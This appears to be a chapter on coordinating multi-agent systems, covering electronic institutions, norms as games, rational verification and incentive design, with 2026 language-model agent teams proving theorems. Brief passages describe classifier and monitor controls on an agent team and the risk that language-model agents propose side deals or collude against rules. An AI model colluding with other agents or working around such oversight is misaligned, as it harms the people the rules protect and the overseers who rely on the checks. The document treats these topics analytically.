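In one run of an auction, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at €18. The scene manager rejected the bid because the specification didn't allow it.

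The parts order could pass through an institution with four scenes:

| Scene | What the software permits | What it cannot ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The supplier makes an offer, and the manufacturer accepts by paying £5,000 into an account that the institution holds | That the supplier can make the parts |
| Production | The supplier reports a forecast by noon each day, and may propose new terms if it is too low | That the forecast is honest |
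| Delivery | The carrier reports what it has collected, and the manufacturer signs for what arrives | That the manufacturer counts honestly |
| Settlement | The supplier receives £5 for each part that the manufacturer has signed for, and the manufacturer gets the rest back | That the parts work |

On Wednesday, the supplier's agent has to report a forecast by noon. If it reports 600 parts, the manufacturer's agent learns of the shortfall with two days to spare, and the supplier's governor records an obligation to propose new terms. If the supplier's agent reports nothing by then, the deadline passes and the scene moves to a stage where the manufacturer can cancel the order and recover its £5,000. If the manufacturer instead accepts 600 parts on Friday, the supplier can collect £3,000, and the scene manager would reject a request for the full £5,000.

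Silence on Wednesday now alerts the manufacturer, although it broke no commitment when the agents relied on promises alone. A false forecast raises no alert, because "1,000" is a valid message whether or not it is true. To deal with lies, the institution would need access to the factory's records, or inspections and fines.

Every obligation in AMELI is to send a message in a particular scene, so its software can regiment only agents' messages. The parts are made and moved outside the institution, so the software has to rely on reports of that work. It also has no built-in penalty for an agent that never meets an obligation on its governor's list. Electronic institutions are therefore most effective where the message is the action, as with a bid or a payment.

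### Roles and organisational rules

Before writing such a specification, a designer has to decide what the roles are. Wooldridge, Jennings and David Kinny published a method for doing this, called Gaia, in 2000. The designer describes each role by its permissions, its responsibilities, the tasks it carries out alone and the protocols it uses to deal with other roles. Permissions cover the information that a role may read, change or create. Responsibilities come in two types. Liveness responsibilities state what the role must bring about, and safety responsibilities state what it must always keep true. The supplier's role might look like this:

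```
Role:            Supplier
Protocols:       AcceptOrder, ReportForecast, HandOver
Activities:      MakeParts
Permissions:     reads    order
                 changes  production schedule
                 creates  forecast
Responsibilities
  Liveness:      AcceptOrder, then MakeParts and ReportForecast
                 each day, then HandOver
  Safety:        parts promised <= parts the factory can make
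```

The safety condition fails on Wednesday because the supplier has promised 1,000 parts and can make only 600. A tester can see from the description exactly what to look for, and any agent that meets the description can fill the role.

The original method suited closed systems, whose agents work towards a common goal. Franco Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge extended it to open systems in 2003 by adding organisational rules, which apply to the organisation as a whole. Some of these rules can't belong to any single role. For instance, a rule might say that no firm may both supply an order and inspect it. A designer who looked at the supplier and inspector roles separately could easily miss this rule, because it restricts how firms combine roles.

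Gaia produces a design on paper. Esteva and colleagues criticised it and similar methods for giving too little help with turning a design into running software. AMELI was meant to fill this gap by running the specification directly.

### Rules made by the users

Gaia and AMELI both leave the rules to a designer, but the members of an institution can also write the rules themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without exhausting them. She found that the successful ones tended to follow eight principles. As Johnson notes, Jeremy Pitt and colleagues later formalised such principles for computational agents; they wrote six of them as logical rules that a program can execute.

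Suppose several suppliers share one loading dock. Following the six principles, the firms would define who may use the dock and match the rules to local conditions, for instance by allowing fewer bookings when a bay is closed. The firms that use the dock would vote on changes to its rules, and its monitors would answer to them. Penalties would start small, perhaps with a warning the first time a lorry overstays, and rise with each offence. The firms would also have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. The other two principles apply beyond the dock. Higher authorities should respect the users' right to organise, and large systems should consist of smaller ones in layers.

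In simulations by Pitt and colleagues, groups that followed more of the principles tended to last longer. Simulated agents are much simpler than firms, so these results are limited evidence about real markets. But the formal version of the principles shows that an electronic institution can include procedures for changing its own rules.

### Cases that the designer did not foresee

No designer can anticipate everything agents will need to do. Suppose that on Wednesday the supplier finds 400 parts in stock made of a slightly stronger alloy. The manufacturer would gladly take them, but the production scene has no message for offering a substitute, so the agents can't agree on the substitution inside the institution. Grossi and colleagues make the same complaint about AMELI, which works only if all possible moves are known in advance.

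This problem affects social laws less, because they allow whatever they do not forbid. They therefore let unforeseen actions through, whether helpful or harmful, whereas AMELI blocks unforeseen messages even when both parties would benefit. The better default depends on how much harm the worst unforeseen action could do. It makes sense to block unfamiliar messages that would release money, but to allow unfamiliar proposals that the other side can refuse.

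Broad norms cover more cases than precise ones. "Offer the customer a reasonable alternative" would apply to the stronger alloy, but someone has to decide what is reasonable. Grossi and colleagues point out that even a term like "personal data" needs a specific definition before an institution can apply it. A designer can therefore regiment the few precise rules that matter most and leave broader ones to a judge who acts after the event.

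An institution can also change its rules. AMELI makes this easier because it can load a new specification without reprogramming. But a rule change on Wednesday would alter the terms of an order that the firms agreed on Monday, so the institution needs a rule about when changes take effect.

### Power over the institution

Whoever runs an electronic institution controls what its members can do. The operator of the parts market could refuse to admit a firm, read every bid, or write rules that favour its own subsidiary. AMELI's external agents can communicate only with their governors and have no access to the scene managers that accept or reject their messages. Custers observes that enforcing the law through technology can be much more effective and pervasive than enforcement by people, which makes good rules more reliable but also makes bad ones more dangerous. A governor has no discretion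 to overlook a harmless offence, as a police officer might.

One safeguard is to publish the rules and record how the institution applies them. In the system that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested on language-model agents, a public document lists every sanction and the conditions for it. The program that enforces the rules can take only the steps in that document, and it records each one in a log whose entries nobody can alter. The supplier could use the log to show that the market had fined it for something the rules allowed. The log would help less if the rule itself were unfair.

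Ostrom's principles deal with that problem by giving members a say in the rules and making the monitors accountable to them. But the fairness of a vote depends on how the institution distributes votes. If each firm's votes depended on how much it traded, a large manufacturer could outvote all its suppliers. If each agent had a vote, a firm could gain votes by registering more agents. A supplier that lost such a vote could leave for another market, if there was one, or complain to a court or regulator with power over the operator.

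## Rules that self-interested agents have reason to follow

A firm that dislikes one of the market's rules can break it rather than leave or complain, if breaking it is profitable and nobody is likely to notice. Game theorists therefore judge a rule by what agents do when each pursues its own goals, and much of Wooldridge's later work takes this view.

### The loading-slot game

Suppose two carriers, A and B, share a loading dock, and the market assigns each lorry a slot. Each carrier's agent can follow this rule or send its lorry at any time. The table shows each carrier's daily earnings, with A's first.

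| | B follows | B ignores |
|---|---|---|
| A follows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A ignores | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B follows the rule, A earns 3 by following it and 4 by ignoring it. If B ignores the rule, A earns 1 by following it and 2 by ignoring it. Ignoring the rule is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say that ignoring dominates following. The same is true for B. So both agents ignore the rule and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both followed it. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, because an agent that switched to following the rule would earn 1 instead of 2.

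Now suppose that the market detects a violation with probability p and charges a fine F. Ignoring the rule costs an agent pF on average. Before the fine, ignoring earned exactly 1 more than following, whatever the other agent did, so following dominates once

pF > 1

With a 20% chance of detection, the fine must be above 5. A fine of 6 costs a violator 1.2 on average, which cuts the reward for ignoring the rule from 4 to 2.8 if the other agent follows it, and from 2 to 0.8 if not. Nobody then has a reason to break the rule, but the market must keep paying for inspections, because the agents would stop following the rule without them. If the chance of detection fell to 1%, the fine would have to exceed 100, which is 25 times the most a carrier can earn in a day. A small carrier might go bankrupt before it paid such a fine, so raising the fine further would do little to deter it.

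The chance of detection depends on how the market inspects. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an inspector that audits an action with probability q and checks a few types of claim, chosen at random from a fixed list. If the inspector audits half of all bookings and checks two of five types of claim each time, it has a 20% chance (½ × ⅖) of examining any particular false claim. The checks are light, covering format and consistency between fields, so a consistent lie could pass them. The fine would therefore have to be higher than a 20% chance of detection would require.

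### Normative systems as games

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, applied this reasoning to rules in general. They treat a set of rules as a list of forbidden moves, and each agent decides before it enters the system whether to comply with the whole list or with none of it. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, written in temporal logic, and its utility is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees. If K is the system and K † η is the same system without the moves that the rules η forbid, the benefit of the rules to agent i is

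δᵢ(K, η) = uᵢ(K † η) − uᵢ(K)

If only some agents comply, only those agents give up their forbidden moves, and the benefits change accordingly.

The paper's example has two agents and one resource that they cannot share, such as the dock's only forklift truck. Whichever agent has the truck can keep it or hand it over. With no rules, each agent achieves the fourth of its eight goals, because it may always get the truck later but can never be sure of it. A rule then forbids both agents to keep the truck. If both comply, they take turns, and each is certain to get the truck again and again, which is goal 6. If only the other agent complies, an agent achieves goal 7, because it is certain to get the truck and can then keep it for as long as it likes. The gains over having no rules are:

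| | B complies | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A does not | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents gain if both comply with the forklift rule, a property Ågotnes and colleagues call individual rationality. They call a set of rules a Nash implementation if compliance by everyone is also an equilibrium. The forklift rule is not a Nash implementation, because an agent whose partner complies can raise its gain from 2 to 3 by keeping the truck. An agent loses nothing by complying when its partner does not, unlike a carrier in the loading-slot game. The system can therefore settle into an equilibrium in which one agent always hands over the truck and the other never does.

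The numbers in this table are ranks, so a designer cannot subtract a fine from them as in the loading-slot game. To set a fine, the designer needs to know how much each goal is worth on a scale such as money. But the designer can use the ranks alone to identify which agents a new rule could harm. An agent whose best guaranteed goal is about what must happen on every path loses nothing if everyone obeys the rule, because removing moves cannot make such a goal false. An agent that values its options, such as being able to keep the truck, may lose them.

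A computer can quickly check whether a set of rules is a Nash implementation, but finding one is NP-complete even with two agents. With incentives included, the search is therefore about as hard as it was for social laws, where obedience was assumed.

### When some agents disobey anyway

Some agents will break even a rule that everyone has reason to follow. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) gives three causes. An agent may never have received the message announcing the rule, may break the rule for its own advantage, or may act against everyone's interests, as a computer virus does. Penalties help only with the second cause, and they are hard to impose across national borders. The paper therefore examines how much disobedience there can be before a set of rules stops working.

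In its example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The rule requires an agent that has everything it needs to release it all on its next turn. The aim is for every agent to repeatedly get everything it needs. If a or b keeps the printer, the other never gets it. If c and d both keep their scanners, b never gets one. The aim can therefore be met only if a, b and at least one of c and d comply.

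Ågotnes and colleagues call a group of agents sufficient if its compliance achieves the aim whatever the others do, and necessary if the aim fails unless every member complies. Here a and b are necessary but not sufficient. The resilience of the rules is the largest number of agents that can disobey without defeating the aim, whichever agents they are.

| Situation | Groups whose compliance is enough | Resilience |
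|---|---|---|
| All four agents, with the needs above | a, b and at least one of c and d | 0 |
| Agent a has left | Any two of the other three | 1 |
| All four agents, but each needs only a PC | Any two | 2 |

Checking resilience is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but the analysis can still guide an inspector. In the first situation, inspections should concentrate on a and b, since either can defeat the aim alone, while the aim survives if only one of c and d misbehaves. Fining and inspecting all four equally would waste effort. The analysis also shows that every minimal social law, like the three factories' looser dumping law, fails if any agent it restricts disobeys.

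Different kinds of disobedience deserve different responses. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting a violation from assessing its type. Its system punishes some violators but also records their violations as signs that the rule may need reform. It also punishes trolls, but gives them no influence over reform. A lorry that took another's slot to deliver urgent medicine might belong in the first group.

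### Checking the equilibria before the agents run

The loading-slot game is small enough to solve by hand. For larger systems, Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues developed rational verification, which uses a computer to check what will happen if every agent acts rationally. Ordinary verification checks that a property holds however the rest of the world behaves, which can be far too cautious. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example that if all other drivers might conspire to kill a self-driving car's passenger, the safest strategy is to keep the car locked in a garage.

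Rational verification considers only what the agents would do in equilibrium. A strategy specifies an agent's next action after every possible history. One strategy for each agent, written together as σ, determines a single run of the system, ρ(σ). Let NE(M) be the set of equilibria of the system M, and φ a property in temporal logic, such as □¬crash, which means that the robots never crash. The two main problems are

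E-Nash: is there a σ in NE(M) such that ρ(σ) satisfies φ?

A-Nash: does ρ(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE(M)?

Suppose that each day the supplier's agent decides whether to load the parts and the carrier's agent decides whether to send a lorry. Both have the goal ◇(load ∧ lorry), meaning that the loading and the sending eventually happen on the same day. If both agents act on the first day, they achieve their goal, so the answer to E-Nash is yes for this property. But there is also an equilibrium in which neither agent ever acts, because neither can achieve the goal by acting alone. The answer to A-Nash is therefore no, even though the agents have the same goal.

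Wednesday's shortfall gives a worse result. Suppose the supplier's goal is never to lose the order, the manufacturer's goal is to get 1,000 parts, and the manufacturer will look for another seller only if it receives a warning. Let φ be ◇warning. If the supplier's agent warns and the manufacturer takes its order elsewhere, the supplier would have done better to stay silent. If the manufacturer stays after a warning, it would have done better to leave. No equilibrium contains a warning, so even the answer to E-Nash is no. A designer who learned this before the market opened could change the terms, for example by letting a supplier that warns promptly keep the part of the order it can fill.

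*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a program that performs these checks. It takes a model of the agents, a temporal-logic goal for each agent, and a property to check, and reports whether the property holds in some or all equilibria. It can also construct the agents' strategies.

Computation is the main obstacle. With goals and properties in linear temporal logic, both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. Ordinary verification for the same logic is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a moderate amount of memory but can still take a long time. Rational verification is also PSPACE-complete if agents want to maximise their average payoff instead of satisfying a formula, as *On the Complexity of Rational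 Verification* (2022) shows for E-Nash. Businesses care about average profit more often than about a logical formula, so this easier case may also be more realistic.

### Removing bad equilibria

Suppose that the carriers in the loading-slot game meet every day for ever and care only about their average earnings. Following the rule can then be an equilibrium without any fine, if each agent threatens to ignore the rule for ever once the other has broken it. An agent that broke the rule would earn 4 for one day and at most 2 a day afterwards. But both agents always ignoring the rule is also an equilibrium, and so is taking turns to ignore it, which earns each an average of 2.5 a day. So the property "both agents follow the rule again and again" holds in some equilibria but not in all.

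An average fine just above 1, which was enough in the one-day game, removes the equilibrium in which both agents always ignore the rule, but not the one in which they take turns. Each agent then earns (5 − pF)/2 on average. If an agent stops taking its turn, its partner can ignore the rule every day and leave it with 1. Taking turns ceases to be an equilibrium only when (5 − pF)/2 falls below 1, which requires

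pF > 3

With a 20% chance of detection, the fine must now exceed 15, not 5. The equilibrium that requires the higher fine is far-fetched because in it each agent threatens to punish the other for obeying the rule, and would pay fines to do so. A designer who insists that a property hold in every equilibrium may therefore raise fines to prevent behaviour that no real agent would show.

*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies how to change agents' payoffs to get better equilibria. In its model, an outside principal pays agent i a subsidy κᵢ(s) each time the system enters state s. The sum of these subsidies over all agents and states must not exceed a budget β. Weak implementation requires at least one equilibrium with the desired property, while strong implementation requires that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium has the property.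 Both problems are PSPACE-complete for properties in linear temporal logic, and easier for a restricted part of that logic.

In the repeated loading-slot game, weak implementation costs nothing, because a good equilibrium already exists. For strong implementation, a flat subsidy for following the rule would have to exceed 3, by the same arithmetic as the fine. The model allows only whole numbers, so each agent would receive 4 in each of the two states where it has followed the rule, at a total cost of 16. This total counts each subsidy once, however often the market pays it. Once both agents followed the rule, the market would pay out 8 a day indefinitely. A fine would bring in nothing and cost only the inspections, so it would be cheaper whenever the market has the power to impose it.

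A property can also hold in an equilibrium that gives every agent a low payoff. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) therefore considers the agents' total welfare as well.

*Incentive Design for Rational Agents* (Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2024) compares fixed incentives with ones that depend on history. In its example, two firms share a river with a village downstream. A firm earns 0.4 in each round if it discharges its waste untreated and 0.2 if it cleans it first. In one equilibrium, both firms discharge and the river gets one unit dirtier in each round until it becomes permanently unusable. A tax above 0.2 on each discharge would make cleaning more profitable.

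A static scheme sets the tax based only on the present state, while a dynamic one can also use the past, for example by charging more for a firm's tenth discharge than for its first. Hyland and colleagues show that dynamic schemes can achieve more. Checking either type of scheme is 2EXPTIME-complete, but finding a dynamic one with their method may take exponentially longer than finding a static one. A regulator might reasonably prefer a static tax that it can check and explain.

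### Goals that nobody can write down

All these methods require information about what the agents want. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the principal knows the whole game, including every agent's payoffs. Nobody can extract such payoffs from a language model. Its instructions are ordinary sentences, such as "keep delivery costs low and respect the dock's rules", which do not specify how large a saving would justify a missed slot.

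*AI Mediators* (2025) avoids this difficulty by treating the agents' owners as the players. Each owner chooses an agent, and the owner's payoff is its expected profit when the chosen agents interact, minus the cost of training and running its own agent. Only the owners need to be rational. A carrier that kept receiving fines would replace or reconfigure its agent, even if the agent never worked out that pF was greater than 1. This is probably the most useful way to apply game theory to language-model agents, but it requires that the fine reach the owner and that the owner can predict how its agent will fare against the others. An update to any of the underlying models could make that prediction wrong.

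### Agents that do not choose rationally

The assumption of rational choice fails more clearly. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and its training does not ensure that it picks the dominant action. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) notes that researchers in formal verification have mostly preferred deterministic agents, then turns to systems that involve chance. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents learn strategies for goals they achieve only with some probability. The paper allows approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. Park, Lee and colleagues design contracts for agents that are still learning, a complication earlier methods often ignored.

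*A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) models agents that weigh the benefit of a choice against the mental effort of departing from their beliefs and habits. If a carrier's agent behaved like this and was used to docks without slots, an average fine of 1.2 might not change its behaviour, even though following the rule would be slightly more profitable.

Equilibrium also requires agents to know a lot. Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, object that it assumes each agent knows the others' strategies completely. They assume instead that all the agents are rational, that all know this, that all know that they know it, and so on. Agents then don't need to know each other's strategies, but this is still a demanding assumption for language models. Dominance requires less knowledge, because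 if the fine makes following the rule better whatever the other carrier does, an agent needs to understand only its own payoffs. A designer of rules for language-model agents should therefore aim for dominance where feasible.

Researchers have barely begun to apply formal verification to language-model agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known earlier work that used it to check whether such agents conform to a negotiation protocol. The paper's software checks individual messages while the agents run, which is practical in a live system. These checks can catch an invalid offer but cannot show how the agents would behave in situations that have not yet arisen.

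### Side deals

In an equilibrium of this kind, no agent can gain by departing from the rule alone, but several might gain by departing together. In the loading-slot game, a private agreement between the carriers would do no harm, because their combined earnings are highest, at 6, when both follow the rule. In the river example, however, the two firms together earn 0.8 in each round by polluting and 0.4 by cleaning, while the village bears the damage. A tax that would deter either firm alone might fail if each helped to hide the other's discharges. Side deals are therefore most dangerous when a rule protects someone outside the group that has to follow it.

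Hyland and colleagues also analyse equilibria that withstand departures by groups of up to m agents. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, extend rational verification to agents that can make binding agreements. An outcome is then stable only if no group could make all its members better off by departing from it. Hyland then lets agents change one another's incentives by transferring limited resources, so that bribes and compensation become part of the game.

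Language-model agents can propose such deals in ordinary language over any channel they can use, and researchers have tested whether simulated firms run by language models collude. An electronic institution that admits only listed messages makes such deals harder to propose. But two suppliers could still coordinate through the prices they are allowed to submit, so an inspector would need to compare their bids over time as well as check each one.

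## The case for a central coordinator

Fines and inspections are for dealing with agents that belong to other people. A company that owns every agent in a system can give them all the same goal and put them under an orchestrator, a central program or agent that assigns work to the others and combines the results. On this view, the builders of a team of agents need capable models, automatic checks, and either an orchestrator or a shared workspace, but they need little of the theory of commitments, norms and incentives.

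Many builders seem to agree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, has less than a page on agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. The practical guides concentrate on how to divide work. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes an orchestrator that starts a subagent for one limited task, and the subagent ends when the task is done. In an agent team, workers instead claim tasks from a shared queue and keep running between tasks, so they build up knowledge of their part of the job.

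### A thousand agents and one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Dozens of Anthropic's agents, directed by a researcher, first did this in September 2026. They took 11 days.

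Those agents worked through a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), earlier attempts without it failed because the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. The platform keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements agents have split it into, and an agent can ask which unproved pieces are ready to work on. The graph is much like Jennings's goal graph, with each split statement as an AND goal that requires proofs of all its parts.

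In November, Anthropic repeated the task without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), the definitions that the statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the September proof. The team worked like this:

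1. The lead splits the problem into parts and assigns them to the helpers, who check with the lead if a task is unclear.
2. Agents claim tasks in a shared Postgres database, where they also exchange notes and log finished work.
3. Each agent works on its own virtual machine and on its own branch of the project's files. It writes a proof in Lean and checks it with Lean's tools.
4. The agent submits its proof to the main branch, where a grader checks it.

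The team finished in 28.7 hours, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) rounds to 30. It used about two billion output tokens, a third of September's total, and wrote a proof of a little under two million lines, one-seventh the length of September's.

Jennings expected a central controller to become a bottleneck. The database reduces that danger, because a thousand agents can write to it at once and read one another's results there without sending everything through the lead. The engineers ran into a hardware bottleneck instead. When all the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart.

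Nobody had to trust the helpers, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, no matter who wrote it. But Lean cannot check whether the agents have proved the right theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a separate program therefore confirmed that the final statement of the September proof matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

Anthropic also controlled what the agents could do. No agent had internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor reviewed the team's actions. Anthropic could impose these checks itself, whereas the operator of an electronic institution would have to persuade outside firms to accept them.

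Martin calls the run a toy experiment. It does not show that a lead and a database coordinate agents better than Prove2Me, because the November team also had a newer model, many more agents and the 47 lemmas. The lead started with a list of milestones, which covered part of the planning, and the agents had a human proof to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem thinks the September result shows what formalisation can now do but shows nothing about mathematics.

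### Problems with no proof to follow

Agent teams have also solved previously unsolved problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, settling a question open for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents found the singularity under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

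The agents took about 88 hours. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem. That is roughly one message per 48,000 tokens, which suggests the agents spent much more effort on their own work than on communicating. Formalising and verifying the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

Software is also easy to test automatically. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler in a shared codebase without active human intervention. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

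These successes don't prove that a team needs a leader. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those sections. Within them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

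Anthropic also had teams build a computer game, and told some of them to take their assignments from an agent designated chief executive. This made little difference, and all the games were bad. Games are hard to check automatically for quality, and their parts depend heavily on each other. The evidence therefore supports using shared workspaces and automatic checks for work that divides well more strongly than it supports putting one agent in charge.

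A single agent is often enough. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that multi-agent set-ups typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for each other. It advises using several agents only when the benefit justifies the cost.

### Four charges against the name "multi-agent"

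In a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, La Malfa and colleagues, including Wooldridge, argue that most teams of language models are called "multi-agent systems" but lack the substance of one. They make four criticisms and present the main replies. Systems from 2026 have since provided evidence on several of those replies.

La Malfa and colleagues' first criticism is that language-model agents lack native social behaviour. Developers train each model by itself to answer users, then make several models cooperate by giving them scripted roles, a workflow or an orchestrator. Some of these systems do little more than take a majority vote. The researchers cite a survey that traced 37% of failures in such systems to misalignment or poor coordination between agents, and want developers to train models on cooperation and competition from the start.

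The published reply is that models need no such training, because orchestrators and workflows can manage the interaction. The Fermat team supports this reply for teams with a lead, but it doesn't show that the agents could have succeeded as equals. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will stop relying on elaborate prompts to manage how agents interact. The charge therefore still applies to agents without a clear hierarchy.

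La Malfa and colleagues also object that researchers build the agents' environments around language models. In about 110 papers that test or evaluate such systems, they found that most environments were deterministic, changed in discrete steps and consisted of text. Language models fit such environments poorly because they can give different outputs for the same input and lose track of what has happened. In the Camel framework, paired agents sometimes swapped roles by mistake or got stuck in endless exchanges. An orchestrator that is itself a language model may likewise confuse which agent did what.

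*Contemporary Agent Technology* explains the memory problem by comparing language models with the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s:

| | Knowledge-based system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of its knowledge | Explicit facts and if-then rules | Numerical weights from training |
| How to give it a new fact | Add the fact to the knowledge base | Include it in the prompt, which works only for that session, or retrain the model |
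| How it answers | By logical inference that developers can trace | By predicting likely text, which may be false |
| Response to an unforeseen question | It fails or has no answer | It usually gives a plausible answer |

The position paper replies that most practical tasks don't need open environments and that better models will have better memories. The Fermat team suggests a third reply. Its database stores explicit facts, so once one agent has recorded a finished proof, every other agent can look it up. Lean returns the same result for a given proof however much the models' outputs vary. Neither tool requires its users to be language models, and a person could submit a Lean file in the same way. The 2026 systems have therefore met the criticism for this kind of work.

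Asynchronous agents start and finish their tasks independently, so one may receive new data before it has dealt with the last batch. Designers then have to decide whether to store the data or tell the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed such interactions, in a literature of over 1,400 papers. The larger number comes from a public list that they cite for scale, so the proportion is not exact, but asynchronous designs were clearly rare. Most systems ran their agents in sequence, or in parallel without letting them interact freely.

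The Fermat team answers this part of the charge. Its thousand agents ran on separate machines, and database transactions handled their simultaneous writes.

La Malfa and colleagues criticise the use of natural language as well as the lack of asynchrony. They object that ordinary sentences are ambiguous and take a lot of compute to generate. "A car is coming", for example, may be information, a warning or an order to move. The published reply argues that natural language is good enough and that researchers are finding ways to make it more efficient. One method reduced token use by 28–73%, but it needed compute-intensive optimisation that didn't transfer to other tasks. The Fermat team's task claims and completion records can be structured data, while its notes can remain in ordinary language. This is close to what the critics recommend, although a database of tasks has nothing like FIPA's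 formal definitions of "agree" and "inform".

The last criticism concerns emergence, meaning group behaviour that the members do not show on their own. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour among language models, only a few defined clear measures. In most, researchers ran a simulated society and reported whatever looked interesting. Defenders reply that biologists and economists also recognise emergence by observation, as with flocks of birds and market crashes.

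A finished proof shows what a team produced but little about how it organised itself. Anthropic's game experiment measured organisation more directly, by tracking the share of proposed code changes that teams merged and how much of each file other agents had written. Some models merged most of their changes only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Without the second measure, an observer could have mistaken this for good teamwork. But both measures are of coordination, and researchers who claim that a society of agents has developed something new still need to define "something new" in a way that could prove them wrong.

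### Whether claiming a task is a commitment

The builders of the 2026 systems chose their tools for practical reasons. Martin explains that the engineers chose an SQL database because it is a general way to organise information, handles many simultaneous writes and is already familiar to Claude. *Contemporary Agent Technology* notes that some classical agent platforms have not kept up with modern software standards. Even so, the agents' use of the database closely resembles Jennings's theory.

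Suppose that helper 412 wants to work on statement 17. It could claim the statement with an instruction like this:

```
UPDATE tasks SET holder = 'helper_412'
WHERE id = 17 AND holder IS NULL;
```

If another helper tries to claim statement 17 at the same moment, the database processes one instruction first. The second instruction then changes nothing, because the task already has a holder.

The claim is a commitment in Jennings's sense. The other agents can see from it what helper 412 is going to do, so they can choose different work and plan to use its result. By logging the finished proof, the helper also does what Jennings's social conventions require once a commitment is satisfied. The instruction has no convention for dropping the claim, a gap that a designer would notice by using Jennings's model as a checklist. If the helper's machine crashes, statement 17 will look taken for ever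 unless the claim expires or the lead can reassign it.

The claim is harder to call a social commitment in Singh's sense, because the entry names no creditor, no result that the helper owes and no deadline. By claiming the task, helper 412 reserves it but doesn't promise to finish it. If the helper gives up, it has breached nothing, and the lead can pass the task to someone else. The table would need more columns to record a commitment such as C(helper 412, lead, lemma 16 proved, statement 17 proved by noon). The grader already checks the proof, so nobody would have to take the helper's word that it had discharged the commitment.

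Whether this vindicates the theory is debatable. Database engineers worked out how to handle simultaneous changes to a record without any theory of agents, and people can invent a task queue without knowing Jennings's work. But the early attempts to formalise Fermat failed through duplicated work and lost dependencies, two problems that his theory is about, and the remedy was to record who was doing what and what depended on it. The builders needed commitments, but could implement them without a logic of belief and intention.

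### Where the two sides part

If a single company owned the supplier's, carrier's and manufacturer's agents, it could manage the parts order much as Anthropic managed the Fermat proof. On Wednesday the factory's agent would enter its new forecast in the database. The lead would see that 400 parts were missing, assign them to another factory and book a smaller lorry. No agent would gain by hiding the forecast, and the company would have little need for fines or a record of what each agent owed the others.

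With three owners, each of these steps needs someone's consent. The supplier may not want the other firms to see its factory data, and none would readily obey a lead that another firm runs. The lead would also have no common goal to pursue, because the firms have competing interests in the order. And no equivalent of Lean could check from a message whether 1,000 working parts exist.

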